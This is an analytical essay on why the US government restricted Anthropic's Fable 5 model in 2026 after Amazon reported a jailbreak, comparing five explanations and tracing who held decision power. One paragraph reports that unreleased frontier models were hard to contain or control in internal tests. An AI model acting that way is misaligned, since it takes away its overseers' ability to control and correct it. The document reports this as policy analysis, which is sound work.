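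So the critics are right about the most powerful models, at least for that summer, but they have less of a case about AI models in general. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 during the same period, apparently without asking anyone. *The Once and Future Fable 5* treats it as a relatively minor release because Anthropic presented it as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8. This fits an official's earlier statement to Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, summarises one term of Anthropic's settlement as a duty to coordinate future launches with the government, but in practice that duty seems to apply only to launches near the frontier.

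For models at that level, the critics can point to a company that resisted a request and suffered for it. Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials told it to on 12 June, and Lutnick's letter arrived the same afternoon. In that case, officials wanted a model already on sale withdrawn after a report of a specific jailbreak, so OpenAI might still have faced no consequences for refusing to limit its launch. But no sensible company would want to test that, which makes Conner's argument persuasive.

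### The framework that nobody published

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the deadline in Trump's order, but declined to publish it. The framework depends on developers' cooperation and leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading open models from China. He is right, since a Chinese developer has no reason to give the NSA a month's access to its model. But this means the American companies that are easiest to reach get the strictest treatment. The security specialists had made the same complaint about the order in June.

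There are good reasons to keep the hacking test's questions secret. Developers could use them to train their models to pass, and attackers might learn something from them. Neither reason applies to the procedure, which covers how long the government may take, who decides, and what a company can do if it disagrees. Engineers without security clearances may also need to know the threshold, so they can tell whether the model they are training will count as covered.

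The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

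The UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, reported in December that it had also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. This partly answers the question about foreign governments, because it shows that the framework, whatever it contains, did not cut off the UK. Timing could still be a problem, because the order puts the American government's 30 days ahead of access for any other trusted partner. If the British testers count as partners, a developer that uses the full period leaves them less time before launch, and they had already run short of time with Fable 5.

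### Releases after July

As in June, Anthropic offered one model in two versions. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to all users, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than in June.

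Access to the less guarded version was much wider by November than in the spring, when the White House and Anthropic disagreed over additions to the partner list. A hospital's research group or a small security firm could now apply without an invitation. Officials may have relaxed because Mythos-level hacking was no longer so rare, or because they trusted Anthropic's checks more. They may also have reviewed the new model thoroughly under the framework before its release. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the framework is unpublished.

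By then the companies were holding back models themselves. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and six days later Amodei announced the delay in training.

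Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The June executive order does little about such models. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release to partners, and a company that plans no release has no such date. Officials designed the scheme around the risk that outsiders would use a model to attack computer systems. But a model that its developer struggles to control is dangerous even before outsiders use it, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

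## Competing explanations of why the order fell on Anthropic

By the end of June the administration had held back a model from each of two American companies, but it had threatened only Anthropic with prosecution. A Washington Post article republished by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office reported on 18 June that the government had given no official explanation, and that lawmakers wanted to know whether rivals should expect the same treatment. A good explanation has to cover why officials restricted Fable 5, why they did so on 12 June and not at the launch, why they used export law, and why they lifted the controls 18 days later. Officials and commentators have offered five explanations, most of which answer only some of these questions.

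### Anthropic taught officials to be afraid

David Sacks made this argument most sharply in his X post of 13 June, which the blog page *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked the government to regulate it, so Anthropic was responsible for patching any hole in the safeguards, "big or small". On this view, officials took the company at its word. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release in April, then a way around its successor's safeguards was an emergency by Anthropic's own standard.

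Much of the record fits this explanation. QOSHE's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) describes the White House stepping up its response across several agencies within days of hearing about Mythos, after years of AI warnings had made less impression. Officials also judged other companies' models against Mythos. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Amazon's technique also worked on GPT-5.5, which nobody put controls on. If officials had been reacting only to what the technique produced, they should have worried about both models.

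But officials had other ways of learning what Mythos could do. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA already had the model, so the agency could find its hacking abilities alarming without Anthropic's announcement. Tangermann, in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*, thought the administration wanted it both ways when it opposed wider access that spring. The request to OpenAI also counts against this explanation, because officials made it before OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 and so were not responding to a public campaign about that model's dangers. Anthropic's warnings probably made officials afraid sooner, but are unlikely to have caused the fear.

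Some commentators suspect that Anthropic wanted the government to step in. Alberto (2026), in *Kayfable*, argued that the company made a show of withholding Mythos to get officials' attention, then resisted in June because a quiet repair would have kept it from playing the martyr. Spyglass raised a similar possibility but noted that the administration did not seem eager to regulate anyone except Anthropic. This is the main problem with the theory, because inviting action against itself would have been an odd way for Anthropic to seek rules for the whole industry. Anthropic also had senior engineers in Washington within two days of the shutdown, which suggests that it wanted its product back.

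### Officials had stopped trusting the company

Officials told Axios that Anthropic had wasted a second chance. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one said, and then, "They screwed us." The same official said the company had made the wrong choice every time. Officials complained about the partners whose names arrived late, the Korean telecom company, and the calls on 12 June, when they said Anthropic treated Amazon's bypass as trivial.

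Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds a senior official's claim that, during Friday's calls, the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. More importantly, multiple sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the June executive order. If so, the company had strong reason to treat the first complaint with great care. It is unclear what passing the test would have involved, because the agencies had not yet written the procedure.

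Officials were gentler with a company they trusted more, and they softened towards Anthropic once its manner improved, as we would expect if distrust was behind the order. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). These talks began before 12 June, so they were not a response to what happened to Anthropic.

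President Trump's opinion of Anthropic also changed before the company had announced any repair to its models. In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 19 June, he was asked whether he saw the company or Amodei as a national security threat, and answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." After that week's G7 summit, he thought Amodei was "nice" and "smart", and he praised how quickly Amodei had responded.

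Still, the controls stayed in place for eleven days after the president changed his mind, and ended only when Anthropic had a classifier to offer, so politeness alone was not enough to lift them. The officials also had a motive to blame Anthropic's arrogance, because security specialists were attacking the order at the time.

### The administration was punishing an opponent

People who believe the order was retaliation can cite Judge Lin's ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in February. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes an earlier ruling in which she called the government's theory of the company as a potential saboteur "Orwellian". According to a timeline in eWeek, special forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the month before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk.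 Sacks had called Anthropic "woke", and the company had lobbied against the administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

The same administration issued the June order without publishing any criteria. R Street Institute describes it as export control applied selectively to "a disfavored firm". EFF, the digital rights group, sees it as another stage in a "war on Anthropic", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling Is Targeted* reports similar charges from the company's staff. The order also fits a pattern that Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* had already described, in which officials control access to important goods and networks to reward allies and punish enemies. Five days after the shutdown, Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 while Amodei sat across the room.

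Sacks wrote that those tying the order to the Pentagon dispute "are wrong", as Albergotti reported, and a White House official told Axios the dispute was "completely unrelated". These denials are weak evidence, because officials punishing a critic would also deny it and Lin had already rejected the government's stated reasons once.

The administration's actions are better evidence, and they mostly suggest that the order was not a punishment. In February Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked the company's politics, and government lawyers were still defending the designation in the autumn. But in June Trump told Axios that he did not want to shut Anthropic down, though he would not rule out using emergency powers. The published terms of the settlement covered jailbreaks, testing and joint research. They did not mention the limits on military use or require the company to stop criticising anyone.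 An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have used its 18 days of leverage to demand concessions on both.

Different officials were also in charge. A source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, and Bessent had helped reopen talks with Anthropic in April.

A weaker version of the charge could still be true. Even if officials did not set out to punish Anthropic, months of hostility could have made them quicker to believe the worst and less willing to wait for evidence. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", Nolan reported. That was a fair position in the first days, but the request to OpenAI and the quick reversal have since made the national-security explanation more likely.

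### Any developer with such a model would have faced the same

An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first harden its own defences. Taken at face value, this means officials were reacting to the model, and Anthropic was simply the first company to build one at that level.

The best evidence for this is that, two weeks later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices made the request on security grounds, and that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's contract and was on better terms with the White House, so neither a grudge nor bad manners explains the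 request.

However, the order may have caused the request. Once officials had forced Anthropic's best model off the market, they would have had trouble explaining why they let a rival launch a comparable one. The timing of the order is another difficulty. Anthropic had told the government about the release beforehand, and officials let it go ahead on 9 June. They already knew roughly what the model could do, but by 12 June they had become less confident in its safeguards.

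The administration did not keep to the official's rule either. When OpenAI launched its model broadly in July, a White House official disputed that the government had cleared it, saying such permission was not necessary, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That seems inconsistent with a requirement to go through the administration. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also called its limits voluntary. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by its models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a model reaching the wrong hands, which is a different test from whether the government's own defences were ready.

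The explanation is probably right that any company with a model at this level would have come under pressure to hold it back that summer, but that does not mean any such company would have received Lutnick's letter.

### A chance report reached a government without rules

Herrera and Nolan write that the crackdown began "almost by accident". If Jassy had not had a call scheduled about another matter, Amazon and Anthropic might have dealt with the bypass between themselves, as companies usually do with software flaws.

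The officials who heard about Amazon's examples had no procedure that required them to establish how serious the examples were before acting. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes a month of "zigs and zags" on AI rules, which began when Trump delayed his executive order for fear of losing ground to China. According to Axios, Sacks had stepped back from daily work, his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and Bessent and Cairncross were quarrelling over how far the Treasury should be involved. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, and after the letter a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". An official in his position had something to gain from acting decisively.

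This accounts well for the oddest features of the episode, such as the 90-minute deadline, the use of export law to recall a product, and the reported demand for unbreakable safeguards that ended with one new classifier. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, called the logic "opaque" and thought public criticism had helped to loosen the controls. The newsletter post *Fable 6* concluded from the settlement terms that the episode had been unnecessary. In July, Kessler described the limits to Congress as a step toward industry standards, according to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. His description implies more planning than officials had shown at the time.

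But confusion can explain nearly any outcome, so the fact that it fits this one is weak evidence for it. Amazon's report was also not entirely a matter of luck. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before the launch, which led Gizmodo to describe the directive as "already locked and loaded" and Amazon's finding as the last straw. Trump said that "a competitor and a part owner" had "turned Anthropic in", which makes the report sound deliberate. Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks, so if Jassy had said nothing, someone else's report might well have had the same effect a few weeks later.

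### Which of them can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. The model's abilities explain why officials cared, and Anthropic's warnings helped them care sooner. Jassy's call explains the date. Distrust explains how a disagreement about severity became an order within an afternoon, and the lack of rules explains why the order took the form of an export control letter.

The explanations conflict in two ways. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks's post as saying that officials acted "reluctantly". If they mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, then Sacks was wrong, and their treatment of OpenAI was either a coincidence or a way to hide their motive. And if they would have sent the same letter to any developer, then Anthropic's manner on the telephone made no difference, although officials insisted that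 it was decisive.

OpenAI's case cannot settle the second conflict. OpenAI had better relations with the White House, it had not yet released its model, and nobody had publicly reported a bypass. Any of these could account for the gentler treatment. A better comparison would be a company in favour with the White House whose model turned out to have a serious bypass after launch. House members sought this kind of evidence when they asked Lutnick, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

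On present evidence, the main causes were the model's abilities and the absence of rules. Distrust is the most likely reason Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request. A desire to punish Anthropic may have influenced some of the people involved, but it is the least likely of the five explanations to be the main cause.

### Who decided, and how the decision could be undone

Stan ended an article in The Next Web by asking who gets to decide what is safe enough. In 2026, the decision-maker changed from one episode to the next.

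| Episode | Who decided | Under what rule | How it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of the safety policy, February | Anthropic | Its own voluntary policy | Anthropic could rewrite it again, and did so four times by July |
| Pentagon designation, March | Hegseth | Two procurement statutes | By Hegseth or the courts; two courts disagreed, and a request for rehearing was pending in late November |
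| Withholding of Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | None that required it | Anthropic could change its mind at any time |
| Additions to the partner list, spring | Anthropic, subject to officials' objections | None in writing | Anthropic could cut off a partner when officials asked |
| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | Anthropic, after telling the government | Its own policy; the federal scheme did not exist yet | Anthropic could withdraw the model |
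| Export controls, 12 June | Lutnick, on Trump's instructions by one official's account | Export control law, on disputed grounds | Another letter from Commerce, which came after 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | White House offices asked and OpenAI agreed | None in writing | Officials dropped their request after 12 days |

In every row, either the company selling the model or officials who answered to the president made the decision. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no power to decide. Judges were the only independent people with that power, and they became involved after the decisions had been made.

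The decisions with the least legal basis were reversed fastest. That helped Anthropic in June, when it badly needed its product back, but it had to satisfy the same officials who had taken the product away, and it got no ruling on whether they had the authority to do so. The Pentagon case has been slow and expensive, but it has produced sworn evidence, published reasons and a finding that the government broke the law. Anthropic therefore knows far more about why Hegseth acted in February than about why Lutnick did in June. The case produced this record even though, as CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* warned at the start, one of the statutes gives a company no notice and very limited court review.

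### What Anthropic could have done differently

A milder essay from Amodei in January would have changed little, because officials were worried about the model's ability to break into software, which did not depend on what he wrote. Keeping the old safety pledge would not have stopped the launch either, because none of its thresholds covered hacking. Signing the Pentagon's contract might have gotten Anthropic a more patient hearing, but the company would have had to give up two restrictions it considered a matter of conscience. OpenAI did sign, and it still had to hold back GPT-5.6.

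Anthropic could have withheld Mythos Preview quietly in April. Alberto argues that AI companies always hold back their best models and that only Anthropic made a fuss about it. But Anthropic had to tell its partners what the model was for, and not telling the government would have been reckless. The secret would not have lasted, and officials who learned of it from a newspaper would have trusted the company even less.

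The choices of late May and June mattered more. Sending officials the names of the extra partners before giving those partners access would have delayed Anthropic by a few days and removed the most concrete grievance against it. That alone would probably not have prevented the order, since Amazon's report would still have arrived, but it would have weakened the NSA's case for acting fast.

Delaying the launch would have done more. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that model releases would become "increasingly high-stakes", and on the same day Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model. The scheme had not been set up yet, but Anthropic could have offered the time anyway. Thirty days from 2 June would have ended on 2 July, one day after Fable 5 came back. Amazon could have tested the model in the meantime, and a bypass found before the launch would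 have been a routine repair. Anthropic would probably have avoided the order restricting its models, though perhaps not a limited release like the one OpenAI had to accept.

Anthropic's last chance to avoid the order came on the afternoon of 12 June. The government, which issued the order, says a fix or a pause would have prevented it. That is plausible, because a voluntary pause would have given officials what they were asking for. Alberto thinks Anthropic should have complied but concedes that a refusal was fair, since patching one jailbreak does not prevent the next. The company may have feared setting a precedent, but its refusal led to a stronger one and a longer shutdown. Nobody at the company could have been sure of that outcome at 2:30 p.m., but after February they could not have thought this administration unlikely to escalate.

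### The Next Web's two conclusions

Stan's judgement that the crisis was of Anthropic's "own making" is therefore partly right, but mostly for reasons that The Next Web does not give. Its timeline focuses on the essay, the weakened pledge, the share listing and the call for a slowdown, but there is little sign that any of these led to the order. Anthropic probably did contribute to it by giving new partners access before telling officials, launching without waiting for more testing, and refusing a pause. Even these decisions made an order likely only because the government had no milder procedure available, and they do not show that Anthropic deserved to lose its main product.

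The other conclusion, that being safety-conscious makes a company a target, fits the Pentagon dispute much better than the events of June. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for defending its restrictions in public. In June, officials accused it of too little caution. Sacks wrote, perhaps unfairly, that the company had always said safety must come first and had now put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". OpenAI also had to hold back its model, though no one in the administration was calling it alarmist.

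A narrower version of Stan's point is more worrying. Anthropic publicised Mythos's abilities, and its statements then became part of the case against it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. If companies conclude that openness gets their products banned, officials will learn about the next dangerous model later than they learned about Mythos. OpenAI's example is somewhat reassuring, because the company showed the government its model a month ahead and fared better than Anthropic. The safer lesson for developers is therefore to inform officials early rather than withhold information.

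### Asking for a power and objecting to its use

Sacks and others saw hypocrisy in Anthropic's complaint, since two days earlier it had asked for the government to be able to block releases. The two positions are logically consistent, just as someone can want the police to have the power of arrest and still object to an arrest without a charge. Transformer took roughly this position, writing that dangerous models probably do need government oversight and that the order was "no way to do it". Anthropic had also put its conditions for such a power in writing before the order.

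A more serious objection is that the same kind of people would hold the power. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, argues that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions will "inevitably become a tool of political power". If Anthropic believes that officials misused a vague power in June, it needs a reason to expect better of them with a stronger one. Anthropic answers that a statute can constrain officials through deadlines, written reasons and appeals. The Pentagon case gives that answer mixed support. The law helped Anthropic in San Francisco, but two judges in Washington read a different statute generously enough to let the designation stand. Even without a dedicated statute, though, officials could still use export law, which places fewer duties on them.

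Anthropic's actions on 12 June are harder to square with its proposals than its statements are. That afternoon the company relied on its own judgment that the bypass was minor and kept selling the model. It could have suspended Fable 5 for a week and asked CAISI or the UK institute to assess Amazon's paper publicly. No law required this, and the government had not offered such a process. But Anthropic had just told Congress that a company should not be the final judge of whether its own model is safe, and this was its first chance to apply that principle.
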